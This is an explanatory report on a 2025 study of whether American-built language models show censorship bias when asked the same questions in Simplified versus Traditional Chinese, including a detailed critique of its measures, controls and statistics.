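# Censorship bias in language models' answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese

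## What did the study compare, and why two Chinese scripts?

Censorship bias is a proposed kind of bias in large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The idea is that a model trained on text censored by a state will give answers that lean towards what the censors allow. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, coined the term and looked for the effect in seven models built by American companies. They gave each model the same prompts in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China, and in Traditional Chinese, the standard script in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. They report evidence of censorship bias in every model and call the evidence that it is stronger in answers to Simplified prompts "conclusive".

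The study's opening example is a request for information about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang in north-west China. The answer in Simplified Chinese is largely about language, farming, music, dance and festivals. Politics comes up only in the last sentence, which describes relations between Uyghurs and Han Chinese as somewhat tense in recent years. The answer in Traditional Chinese turns to politics almost at once. According to this answer, the Chinese government is surveilling the Uyghurs, holding them in concentration camps and committing genocide in the name of fighting separatism. It ends with international condemnation. Neither answer is a refusal, and the two differ almost entirely in what the Simplified one leaves out.

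A pair like this illustrates the effect but does not measure it. A model picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt yields different answers on different runs, and anyone choosing an example can pick a stark one. This pair also does not come from the experiment. Ahmed and Knockel (2024) first printed the same two answers, word for word, in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, an extended abstract that was the first version of the project. The 2025 paper credits the answers only to "ChatGPT", but in the abstract they named the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI system that is not among the seven. They also phrased the request differently there (说说维吾尔族吧, roughly "say something about the Uyghurs"). The other five sample pairs in the 2025 paper's appendix have the same origin.

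### The scripts and the controls on what people write in them

The government in Beijing introduced Simplified characters in the 1950s, mostly by reducing the number of strokes. Singapore and Malaysia also use them, and Chinese speakers elsewhere use both sets, so script is only a rough guide to where a text comes from. It is still useful because most people who write in Simplified characters live under one of the world's strictest systems of internet control, while most who write in Traditional characters do not.

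By the usual measure, the internet is much less free in mainland China than in Taiwan. Freedom House, a Washington research organisation, scores internet freedom from 0 (least free) to 100. Its *China* report for 2025, the edition nearest in time to the experiment, gives the country 9 points, and 2 out of 35 on limits on content. Taiwan scored 79 in the same edition, the highest in Asia, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The contrast with Hong Kong is less clear because Beijing imposed a national security law there in 2020, though Ahmed and colleagues are right that Hong Kong lacks the mainland's stringent rules for online platforms.

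Mainland controls shape the written record in several ways. Some text is removed after publication. Censors took down posts about a driver who killed dozens of people in Zhuhai in November 2024, and early in 2025 the internet regulator announced that platforms had removed more than a million items in a clean-up campaign. The national firewall blocks thousands of foreign sites, which cuts writers off from outside accounts. People must verify their identity before posting on social media. Much also goes unwritten because journalists and ordinary users censor themselves. Freedom House gives China 0 out of 4 points on its question about self-censorship.

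Ahmed and colleagues use the term "sanitized content" for the text that remains after state censorship, including deletions, alterations and self-censorship. The term describes a body of text better than a single page. A mainland article on Uyghur music may be entirely accurate and untouched by censors, but the collection it belongs to is sanitized because articles that would otherwise have appeared alongside it, such as those on the camps, are missing.

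This matters for language models because they learn from existing text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model reads an enormous collection of documents, much of it gathered automatically from the web, and learns to predict the next piece of text from what came before. If most of the Simplified Chinese text about a subject is sanitized, the most likely continuation of a Simplified question about it will resemble sanitized text, even if no one at the company intended that. Yang and Roberts (2021) had shown something similar in simpler software. They trained one set of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it, on the mainland encyclopedia Baidu Baike and another on Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets linked politically sensitive concepts to very different adjectives.

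Censorship bias is the effect that learning from sanitized content has on a model's answers. Ahmed and colleagues expect a model trained on such content to reflect routinely prohibited views less often and permitted views more often. A difference between Simplified and Traditional answers can be seen from the answers alone, but it counts as censorship bias only if censored training text produced it.

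### Why compare scripts instead of languages?

A study could look for such an effect by asking the same question in Chinese and English, but translation changes word choice and grammar. Language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing, so a difference in the answers might reflect the translation rather than censorship. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh had made a similar comparison for Russia, asking chatbots about the Russian government in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

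Two scripts for one language remove most of that problem. Take the prompt about Taiwan:

- Simplified: 告诉我关于台湾的事
- Traditional: 告訴我關於台灣的事

告诉我关于台湾的事 (Simplified) and 告訴我關於台灣的事 (Traditional) both mean "tell me about Taiwan". They have the same grammar and the same nine characters in the same order, but four of the characters are written differently: 诉 and 訴, 关 and 關, 于 and 於, 湾 and 灣. A human reader may see each pair as two ways of writing one character, but Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, lists them separately (湾 is 6E7E and 灣 is 7063). The model therefore receives different input for each script. If its training linked those inputs to different bodies of text, its answers can differ even though the question is the same.

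The sample answers from 2024 did differ by script. The Traditional answer describes Taiwan as an island country and a democracy. The Simplified answer describes it as an administrative region of the Republic of China and notes that unification has not happened. The Republic of China is the official name of the state governed from Taipei. Beijing holds that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic, so the Simplified answer does not quite match its position and was not simply copied from mainland official text.

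The design also makes the answers easier to compare. Before analysing them, Ahmed and colleagues converted every Traditional answer into Simplified characters so that all four measures would work on a single script. A limitation of keeping the wording the same is that the study tests only the effect of the characters. People in Taipei and Beijing also differ in vocabulary and phrasing, and a prompt converted character by character either lacks those cues or carries the same ones in both versions.

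To separate the script of the question from the script of the answer, the researchers also put every request in English and told the model to reply in either Simplified or Traditional Chinese. In this "English pivot", the question is the same apart from that instruction, so any difference between the answers has to come from the script the model writes in.

### What they asked

Every prompt had the form "Tell me about [SUBJECT]". Ahmed and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions, which many studies of political bias use, because earlier research had found that models answer them roughly at random once researchers correct for the order and labelling of the options. An open request is also closer to what people type into a chatbot.

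The subjects came from four lists:

| List | Category | Subjects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored keywords | Anti-government | 206 | Li Hongzhi, Tibetan independence |
| | Pro-government | 130 | Xi Jinping, Communist Party |
| | Sexual | 149 | pornography |
| | Other | 97 | marijuana, "Saddam" |
| Political prisoners | Dissidents | 500 | Chen Guangping, Liang Xiangjiao |
| Hand-picked subjects | Political | 27 | Taiwan, Ukraine |
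| | Religious | 20 | Buddhism, Allah |
| | United States | 18 | Donald Trump, the Democratic Party |
| Control nouns | Random nouns | 491 | |

The researchers drew the keywords from a merged set of blocklists that the Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto group where Ahmed and Knockel work, has collected from Chinese online services. They took the top 1,000 entries, sorted them by hand and removed those that were redundant or that they could not explain, which left 582. Some entries are pro-government because platforms also block the names of leaders to prevent negative discussion of them. The 500 prisoners are a random sample from a database kept by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. The researchers chose the 65 remaining subjects themselves, all from areas that Beijing has a history of controlling.

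Together these 1,147 subjects form the test set. Political prisoners make up 44 per cent of it and sexual terms 13 per cent. Another 18 per cent are subjects censored because they are critical of the Communist Party or the Party is critical of them. Most of the prisoners are not famous, and a model's training data may contain almost nothing about them in either script. The Uyghur example is therefore not typical of the test set.

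Google Translate turned the hand-picked subjects and control nouns from English into Traditional Chinese, and then from Traditional into Simplified. The order matters because simplification merged some characters. For example, Simplified Chinese uses 发 for both 發 ("to emit") and 髮 ("hair"). Converting Traditional to Simplified is therefore nearly mechanical, while the reverse sometimes requires a guess. The blocklist keywords were converted from whichever script they were in to the other one, so for those that began in Simplified, it is a little less certain that the two prompts in each pair mean the same thing.

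The control set helps rule out causes other than censorship. Mainland and Taiwanese writers might differ in style on every subject, or a model might have been trained on far more text in one script and write better in it. Either difference should show up just as much when the subject is an ordinary noun. So the researchers drew 500 random nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and removed the nine that seemed political or otherwise likely to attract Chinese censors. If answers in the two scripts diverge on the test set but not on the remaining 491 nouns, general differences in style or amount of training text are a poor explanation.

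But the random nouns cannot rule out one other explanation. Even without censorship, people in Taiwan and on the mainland could well write differently about politics in particular, and about Taiwan most of all. That difference would produce a gap in the test set but not in the control set, just as censorship bias would.

Each model received each prompt ten times to average out random variation. With 1,638 subjects and two scripts, that made 32,760 requests per model in Chinese and another 32,760 through the English pivot.

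### Which models they tested

The seven models were among the most widely used of their time, and the researchers picked them for that reason: a slant in a popular model reaches more people. They recorded these versions:

| Model | Maker | Version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 |
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | gemini-1.5-flash-002 |
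| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | gemini-1.5-pro-002 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | claude-3-5-haiku-20241022 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | Llama-3.2-8B-Instruct |

The study lists a Llama 3.2 model with 8 billion parameters, which is probably a mistake. Meta released Llama 3.2 with 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion parameters, and the 8-billion size belongs to Llama 3.1, so it is unclear which version the researchers ran.

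They collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025. They ran Llama on their own machine and reached the other six models through the interfaces that the companies sell to programmers, not through the consumer chatbots. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to 0.5, and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. All seven models are now about two years old and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the results may not apply to current systems.

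The study deliberately excludes Chinese-built models such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. Before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company must meet the regulator's requirements. These include keeping a library of at least 10,000 keywords, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, and by November 2025 some 611 generative AI services had completed the mandatory registration. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers, and these differences were larger than those between prompts in Chinese and in English. If a Chinese model's answer resembles censored text, the cause could be the training data or a rule the developer added to comply with the law, and the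 output doesn't show which. American companies had no such law to obey, so if their models' answers also resembled censored text, the training data would be a more likely cause.

The plan changed a good deal after the 2024 extended abstract. Ahmed and Knockel first tried to measure bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo from the probabilities it assigned to the words of a sentence, but OpenAI stopped providing those probabilities, so they decided to judge models by their answers alone. At that stage they planned to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini and Microsoft's Prometheus with a single measure, a classifier that scores how closely an answer resembles censored text. Their trial prompts included pointed questions such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator. For the 2025 experiment, they and a third author, Greenstadt, kept the two scripts, the ten repetitions and the idea of a control group, dropped the pointed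 questions, and added the English pivot and three more measures.

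## How was censorship bias measured, and what did each measure find?

Ahmed and colleagues looked for traces that censored text might leave in a model's answers, because the answers do not show which documents the model learned from. They compared answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese by how often the model refused, how opinionated the answers were, how closely they resembled a mainland Chinese encyclopedia, and how strongly they linked each subject to words of praise or blame.

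Each comparison produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if script made no difference. The researchers counted any p-value below 0.05 as evidence of censorship bias. For refusals, they used a two-tailed test, in which a difference in either direction can count. For all other comparisons, they used one-tailed tests, in which only a difference in the predicted direction counts.

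### Refusals

The researchers found refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry" and for words such as "obscene". They also counted the errors that Google's interface sometimes returns instead of an answer. The search is crude because it could count an ordinary answer about obscenity law as a refusal, and it may not distinguish a refusal to discuss a political prisoner from an apology for knowing nothing about them.

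Fisher's exact test then compared the proportion of refusals in the two scripts. Six of the seven models showed a significant difference on the test set when the prompts were in Chinese:

| Model | Refusals in Traditional | Refusals in Simplified | p-value (test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 524 | 726 | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| GPT-4o Mini | 282 | 220 | 0.0026 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4,392 | 2,665 | 8.8 × 10⁻¹³⁵ |
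| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 677 | 905 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 | 267 | 237 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,511 | 1,078 | 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,182 | 2,019 | 0.041 |
| Total | 9,835 | 7,850 | |

The refusal counts appear to include the control nouns. If they do, each count is out of 16,380 requests per model in each script, and the models refused 8.6 per cent of Traditional requests and 6.8 per cent of Simplified ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for 1,727 of the 1,985 extra refusals in Traditional.

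Ahmed and colleagues name GPT-4o as the only model that refused more often in Simplified, but by their own counts Gemini 1.5 Pro did too, with 905 refusals in Simplified and 677 in Traditional. The other four models with a significant difference refused more often in Traditional. Models that had learned to refuse from mainland text would be expected to do the opposite, but the difference still counts as evidence of censorship bias under the two-tailed rule.

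The researchers accepted either direction because, they reasoned, refusals come largely from safety training, in which developers later teach a model to decline certain requests. Unequal refusals may well mean that this training affected the model differently in the two scripts, but that has little to do with Chinese censors. Sexual terms drew more refusals than any other category, and most subjects that triggered a refusal in one script also did so in the other (767 prompts in both, 365 in only one).

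Refusals also affect the other measures, because the researchers removed them before analysing anything else. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused about 27 per cent of requests in Traditional Chinese and 16 per cent in Simplified, so its remaining answers in the two scripts cover slightly different mixes of subjects.

### Sentiment

If censorship suppresses opinion, answers shaped by it should be more neutral. To test this, the researchers used a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that a developer had trained further to recognise sentiment in 12 languages. It gives each answer a positive, a negative and a neutral score, each between 0 and 1. The opinion score is the sum of the positive and negative scores.

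The researchers compared the scores with a one-tailed Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the answers from both scripts together and gives the probability that the Traditional answers would rank at least as high as they do by chance. With Chinese prompts, the Traditional answers were significantly more opinionated in GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had the lowest p-value (about 10⁻³⁶). Gemini 1.5 Pro (p = 0.27) and Llama (p = 0.81) showed no significant difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's p-value was 1.0, which in a one-tailed test means that its Simplified answers were more opinionated.

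The opinion score treats praise and criticism alike, which is a weakness because official Chinese writing is often far from neutral. In one sample pair from GPT-3.5 Turbo, about the Communist Party, the Simplified answer is full of approval: the Party exists to seek the people's happiness, and its leaders are widely respected. The Traditional answer is drier and ends with criticism of the Party's record on human rights and free speech. The Simplified answer reads much more like propaganda, but it might well get the higher opinion score and so count as evidence against censorship bias.

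In every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answers about pro-government subjects such as Xi Jinping were on average more positive in Simplified Chinese and more negative in Traditional. The same six models were more positive about dissidents in Traditional. One would expect this pattern from censored training text, but Ahmed and colleagues compare only averages and report no significance tests for individual categories.

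Sentiment scores also don't measure which side an answer takes, since a sympathetic account of a prisoner's mistreatment is full of negative words. The Traditional Chinese answer about the Uyghurs, which mentions camps and genocide, would presumably score as strongly negative even though it sides with them. More positive answers about dissidents could therefore mean more admiration for them or less detail about what happened to them.

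### CensorshipDetector

The researchers built their own classifier to measure resemblance to censored text more directly. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on articles from two Chinese-language encyclopedias. The censored examples were 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike, where editors must register under their real names, reviewers check changes before publication, and pages on national leaders and political events must cite state media. The uncensored examples came from a November 2023 copy of Chinese Wikipedia. China blocks Wikipedia, and the site's Chinese-language editors have rejected proposals to follow Beijing's rules in return for access.

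The resulting classifier, CensorshipDetector, scores each text from 0 (like uncensored text) to 1 (like censored text). The researchers held back a fifth of the encyclopedia articles for testing, and the classifier labelled 99.98 per cent of them correctly.

A result that close to perfect suggests that the two encyclopedias are easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to censorship. Most encyclopedia entries are not about politics. The sample of Baike articles that the researchers released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes entries on *Homo erectus*, the dollar sign and a format for university entrance exams. Some articles repeat their opening paragraph. Others have a space between every character, and one of these includes the labels of buttons on the web page. A classifier can learn to recognize Baike articles from quirks like these, and the only cleaning step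 that Ahmed and colleagues describe is removing non-Chinese text.

They therefore ran a harder test, on news articles from sources the classifier had not seen:

| Source | Articles | Classified correctly | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state media | 3,007 | 2,803 (93%) | 0.93 |
| New York Times, Chinese edition | 2,032 | 1,769 (87%) | 0.13 |

The overall accuracy was 91 per cent, so CensorshipDetector had learned something that carries over from encyclopedias to news. The researchers take this as a sign that it detects censorship and not just cultural differences in writing between the two encyclopedias. The test does not establish that, because in both rounds the censored text came from mainland publishers and the uncensored text from American organisations. A classifier that recognised only mainland prose could also have scored well.

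Hugging Face's *CensorshipDetector* page describes both training collections as Simplified text, which should have stopped the classifier from relying on the script itself. It could still rely on regional vocabulary, because converting characters does not change word choice. The word for "software", for example, is 軟體 in Taiwan and 软件 on the mainland. Converting a Traditional answer character by character turns 軟體 into 软体, which uses Simplified characters but is still the Taiwanese word.

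To compare the models, the researchers classed every answer that scored above 0.5 as censored and ran a one-tailed Fisher test on the proportions. Ahmed and Knockel had planned in 2024 to compare average scores for each prompt instead. With the 0.5 cutoff, a borderline answer at 0.51 counts the same as a clear case at 0.99.

With Chinese prompts, the classifier labeled significantly more Simplified than Traditional answers as censored for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 (p < 0.001 for each). Ahmed and colleagues conclude from these p-values that the classifier's limitations are "negligible" here. But small p-values only make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference, and they can't show whether the classifier was responding to censorship or to style.

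GPT-4o Mini showed no significant difference. For both Claude models, the classifier put almost none of the Simplified answers in the censored class, but a substantial share of the Traditional ones. The study records this large difference as an absence of evidence because it used a one-tailed test, which only detects more censorship in Simplified answers. It is hard to see why censorship would make Claude's Traditional answers look more like Baidu Baike than its Simplified ones. Either something unusual happened in Claude's training, or CensorshipDetector picks up features of a text that are unrelated to censorship.

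### Word embeddings

The last measure concerns the associations between words across all of a model's answers. The researchers used Doc2Vec, a method for turning texts into vectors, or lists of numbers. *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (Le and Mikolov, 2014) introduced it as Paragraph Vector. The researchers chose a version called distributed bag of words, in which each document begins with an arbitrary vector. The software repeatedly picks a word from the document, tries to predict it from the vector and adjusts the vector to improve the prediction. Documents with similar vocabulary end up with similar vectors.

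Ahmed and colleagues trained one set of 200-number vectors on each model's Simplified answers and another on its Traditional answers. They then measured how close each subject lay to 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives, using cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors A and B:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors' matching entries and adds the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the similarity of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

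A subject's opinion score is its average similarity to the positive adjectives plus its average similarity to the negative ones. Significantly lower scores in Simplified, again by a one-tailed Mann-Whitney test, count as evidence of censorship bias. With Chinese prompts, three models met that standard: GPT-4o (p = 0.031), Claude Haiku (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁷⁴) and Claude Sonnet (p ≈ 10⁻⁷³).

The other four models had p-values of 1.0, so their Simplified answers linked the subjects more closely to opinionated adjectives than their Traditional answers did. The embedding and CensorshipDetector results conflict for nearly every model. The Claude models show the strongest bias on one measure and the reverse of bias on the other, while both Gemini models and Llama show the opposite combination. Only GPT-4o meets the standard on both measures.

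There are technical reasons to give this measure less weight. Two separately trained sets of vectors can differ in their general level of similarity, which would shift most of the subjects at once and produce a tiny p-value even if the political content of the answers did not differ. It is also unclear where the adjectives' vectors came from. Le and Mikolov explain that the distributed bag-of-words version does not need to store separate word vectors. Some software can train word vectors alongside the document vectors or treat a single word as a very short document, but Ahmed and colleagues do not say whether they did either.

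### The English pivot

With the request in English, only the script of the answer varied. The number of models with significant results changed as follows:

| Measure | Chinese prompts | English pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 (all but Llama 3.2) | 6 (all but GPT-4o) |
| Sentiment | 4 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 6 (all but Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| CensorshipDetector | 4 (GPT-4o, both Gemini models, Llama 3.2) | 3 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
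| Word embeddings | 3 (GPT-4o, both Claude models) | 0 |

When requests about dissidents were written in English, refusals fell by about half, to 4,505 for answers in Traditional Chinese and 4,236 for answers in Simplified. Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed its earlier pattern, refusing more often when told to answer in Simplified (700 times) than in Traditional (570).

Llama's result on refusals is probably an error. Its published counts, 178 in Traditional and 161 in Simplified, are too close to produce the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹². Llama also failed to answer in Chinese characters 975 times when told to use Traditional, but only 22 times when told to use Simplified. Many of these failed answers were in pinyin, which spells Chinese in Latin letters. The researchers probably included these failures in the refusal test by mistake. If so, the correct number of models with a difference in refusals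 is five.

Sentiment gave stronger evidence of bias in English than in Chinese, but its direction was harder to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed bias on this measure only in English. Ahmed and colleagues report that answers in Traditional Chinese were more positive about anti-government subjects in every model, and that the same held for every other category except the United States. Taken literally, that includes pro-government subjects, although most models were also more negative about those in Traditional. Answers that are both more positive and more negative are more opinionated, but not more critical of Beijing.

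On CensorshipDetector, the pivot changed which models showed the effect. Only GPT-4o had a significant result both with and without the pivot. In both Gemini models and Llama, the difference disappeared or reversed with the pivot, with p-values of 0.97 or more. The difference became strongly significant in GPT-4o Mini and narrowly significant in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (p = 0.04), after going in the opposite direction from the one expected when the prompts were in Chinese.

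Ahmed and colleagues conclude that asking in English reduced censorship bias in most models without removing it, and that the bias probably depends on the language of both the prompt and the answer. The evidence for an effect of the answer's language is good, since a difference in sentiment persisted in six models when only the instruction in the question changed. The evidence for an effect of the prompt's language is weaker. CensorshipDetector and the embeddings showed less bias when the question was in English, but sentiment showed more. The pivot also changed the question's language, not only its script. The study did not test questions in Simplified with answers in Traditional, or the reverse, which would have varied the scripts of the question and answer independently.

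## How strong is the evidence, and have others found the same difference?

Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in every model because each model had at least one significant result on the sensitive subjects. This standard is low because each model had eight tests (four measures, each with Chinese and with English prompts), and eight independent tests have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold. The study's design implies a stricter standard, that a difference points to censorship only if it appears for the sensitive subjects and not for the control nouns. The paper's appendix gives p-values for both, but its summary table covers only the sensitive subjects.

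### Sensitive subjects and ordinary nouns

The table below shows how many models had a significant result on each measure. These totals were counted for this report from the p-values published by Ahmed and colleagues, who do not give the totals themselves.

| Measure | Chinese prompts, test set | Chinese prompts, control set | English pivot, test set | English pivot, control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
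| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Sentiment | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| CensorshipDetector | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Word embeddings | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 28 | 17 | 8 | 15 | 13 |

With Chinese prompts, the test set has about twice as many significant results as the control set, as the censorship hypothesis predicts. But more than half of the difference comes from results on refusals, and most of those are in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts. With the English pivot, the two sets have almost the same number of significant results. The paper's text makes the pivot look better than it was, because it names only two models with a significant control result on sentiment and two on embeddings, while the appendix shows four on sentiment and three on embeddings.

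If script made no difference to answers about ordinary nouns, one or two of the 28 tests should be significant by chance. The control set produced 8 and 13 significant results. So these models write differently in the two scripts even on subjects that aren't sensitive, and some of the differences on sensitive subjects probably have the same cause.

A stricter count keeps a result only if it points towards more censorship in Simplified and has no significant counterpart in the control set. For refusals, that means more refusals in Simplified. The working for two models, with Chinese prompts, is as follows:

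| Model and measure | Test set p | Control set p | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, refusals | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | Yes (more in Simplified) |
| GPT-4o, sentiment | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.04 | No (nouns differ too) |
| GPT-4o, CensorshipDetector | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, embeddings | 0.031 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refusals | 0.041 | 0.0010 | No (more in Traditional, and nouns differ too) |
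| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sentiment | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CensorshipDetector | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, embeddings | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷³ | 8.7 × 10⁻²⁷ | No (nouns differ too) |

Of the 17 significant results with Chinese prompts, eight pass. Three are for GPT-4o and two are for Gemini 1.5 Pro (refusals and CensorshipDetector). GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku have one each, on sentiment, and Gemini 1.5 Flash has one on CensorshipDetector. None pass for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or for Llama 3.2, whose only significant result, on CensorshipDetector, also appears for the nouns.

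Under the same rule, five results remain with the English pivot: sentiment in GPT-4o, Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and CensorshipDetector in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across both kinds of prompt, every model therefore has at least one remaining result. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two results are marginal (p = 0.018 and 0.04), and no model has a remaining result on the same measure in both conditions.

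### Statistical objections

Counting significant results is a rough way to compare two sets of different sizes. The control set has 491 subjects and the test set has 1,147, so the same effect is harder to detect in the control set. Suppose the choice of script had the same small effect on both sets. If the test set gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.01, the control set would typically give about 0.06, which is not significant, and the study would record censorship bias where there was none.

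This objection mainly affects two of the eight surviving results, the ones for refusals. In the other six, the control p-value is 0.76 or higher, so the nouns showed no tendency in the predicted direction. For refusals, Gemini 1.5 Pro's control p-value was 0.083, and a control set as large as the test set could well have pushed it below 0.05.

Very different p-values can also come from effects of similar size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's embedding result has a p-value of 10⁻⁷³ for sensitive subjects and 10⁻²⁶ for nouns. By a rough conversion that counts each subject once, an opinion score picked at random from the Traditional embeddings is higher than one picked from the Simplified about 72 per cent of the time for sensitive subjects and 70 per cent for nouns, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures are about 84 and 78 per cent. Nearly all of the apparent bias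 in these two models' embeddings is therefore a general difference between the scripts.

The study also appears to treat ten answers to one prompt as ten independent observations. Counting every answer separately reproduces the published p-value for Gemini 1.5 Flash's refusals almost exactly. Ten answers about the same dissident are likely to resemble one another, so they carry less information than answers about ten dissidents. In the worst case, with all ten alike, the effective sample is a tenth of the size. The p-value for GPT-4o's refusals would then rise from about 10⁻⁹ to about 0.05, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's p-value on CensorshipDetector would stay below 0.001. The correct p-values lie between the published ones and these worst-case ones. The tests also don't account for each subject appearing in both scripts, which has the opposite effect, because a paired test would remove the variation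 between subjects and might detect smaller differences.

Ahmed and colleagues also did not correct for running many tests. They reply that the usual concern is about a large number of tests producing only a few significant results, whereas most of their test-set results were significant. They published all the p-values so that others could apply a correction. Their reply is convincing against the objection that the whole pattern is due to chance, since 32 of 56 test-set results were significant and chance would produce about three. But individual results could still be due to chance, and the claim about every model depends on those.

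The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 28 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0018. GPT-4o's embedding result and Claude 3.5 Haiku's only remaining result then no longer count. But if the stricter threshold also applies to the control set, the sentiment results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash count again, because the matching control results (0.04 and 0.0022) are no longer significant. The total is still eight, but across four models instead of five. The tally shows that the evidence is uneven, but it can't settle which models are biased, because the results it includes change with the threshold.

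A better analysis would compare the size of the gaps directly. For each subject, average the ten answers in each script and take the difference. Then compute:

extra gap = (average difference on sensitive subjects) − (average difference on control subjects)

If opinion scores were 0.06 higher in Traditional Chinese for sensitive subjects and 0.05 higher for the control nouns, the extra gap would be only 0.01, however small the two p-values were. Resampling whole subjects would give a confidence interval for the extra gap that accounts for the repeated answers on each subject. The smaller control set would widen that interval, but it would no longer make a general difference between the scripts look like a political one.

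The controls could also be closer to the test set. Many of the sensitive subjects are names of political prisoners, whereas the control set contains only nouns. If a model invents biographies for unknown people more often in one script than in the other, that difference could appear as censorship bias in the current design. Adding obscure people with no political history to the controls would show whether this happens.

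### What does CensorshipDetector detect?

Three of the eight surviving results come from CensorshipDetector, so their value depends on whether the classifier responds to censorship or to the style of its sources. Ahmed and colleagues cite its 91 per cent accuracy on news articles, but that test could not distinguish between censorship and mainland writing style.

The control nouns are a better test, because a classifier that responded only to censorship should find no difference between scripts in answers about ordinary nouns. With Chinese prompts, the classifier labelled significantly more Simplified than Traditional answers about these nouns as censored for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.2. With the English pivot it did so for four models, so in all these cases it was responding to something other than censorship. GPT-4o's p-value in the pivot was about as small for the nouns as for the sensitive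 subjects, although there were fewer than half as many nouns, so the underlying difference was probably larger for the nouns.

Converting the answers may be part of the reason. Ahmed and colleagues turned the Traditional answers into Simplified with a program called Hanziconv. Character conversion leaves regional vocabulary unchanged, and it may also produce spellings that are rare in text originally written in Simplified. For example, Traditional Chinese as written in Taiwan uses 著 in both 看著 ("looking at") and 著名 ("famous"), while Simplified has 看着 but 著名. A program that always replaces a character the same way will get one of these wrong.

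Whether the classifier could use such traces depends on how its training text was prepared. Chinese Wikipedia's source text mixes the two scripts, since editors write in either. If the Wikipedia collection was all in Simplified, as the classifier's page on Hugging Face indicates, someone probably converted it, though the paper does not mention this. Traces of conversion would then be common in the uncensored examples from Wikipedia and rare in the censored ones from Baidu Baike. The classifier could learn to associate these traces with uncensored text, and the converted Traditional answers would score lower for that reason alone. One could test this by converting the Simplified answers to Traditional and back and seeing whether their scores fall.

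These faults would affect answers on every subject, but with Chinese prompts the nouns showed no sign of them for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models. In those three models, the classifier detected a difference only on sensitive subjects. A general difference in style or a conversion fault does not explain that well, but the difference could still reflect how mainland writers discuss politics, whether or not they are censored.

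### Other comparisons of the two scripts

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Taiwan AI Labs in Taipei, provide independent evidence. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* compares that Chinese model with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high. The team used o3-mini to turn 1,200 Traditional Chinese news stories, published between March 2024 and February 2025, into open-ended questions in Traditional Chinese, one per story, without names, places or dates. For instance, a report that a factory had laid off 500 workers would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. They then used o3-mini to translate the questions into Simplified Chinese and English.

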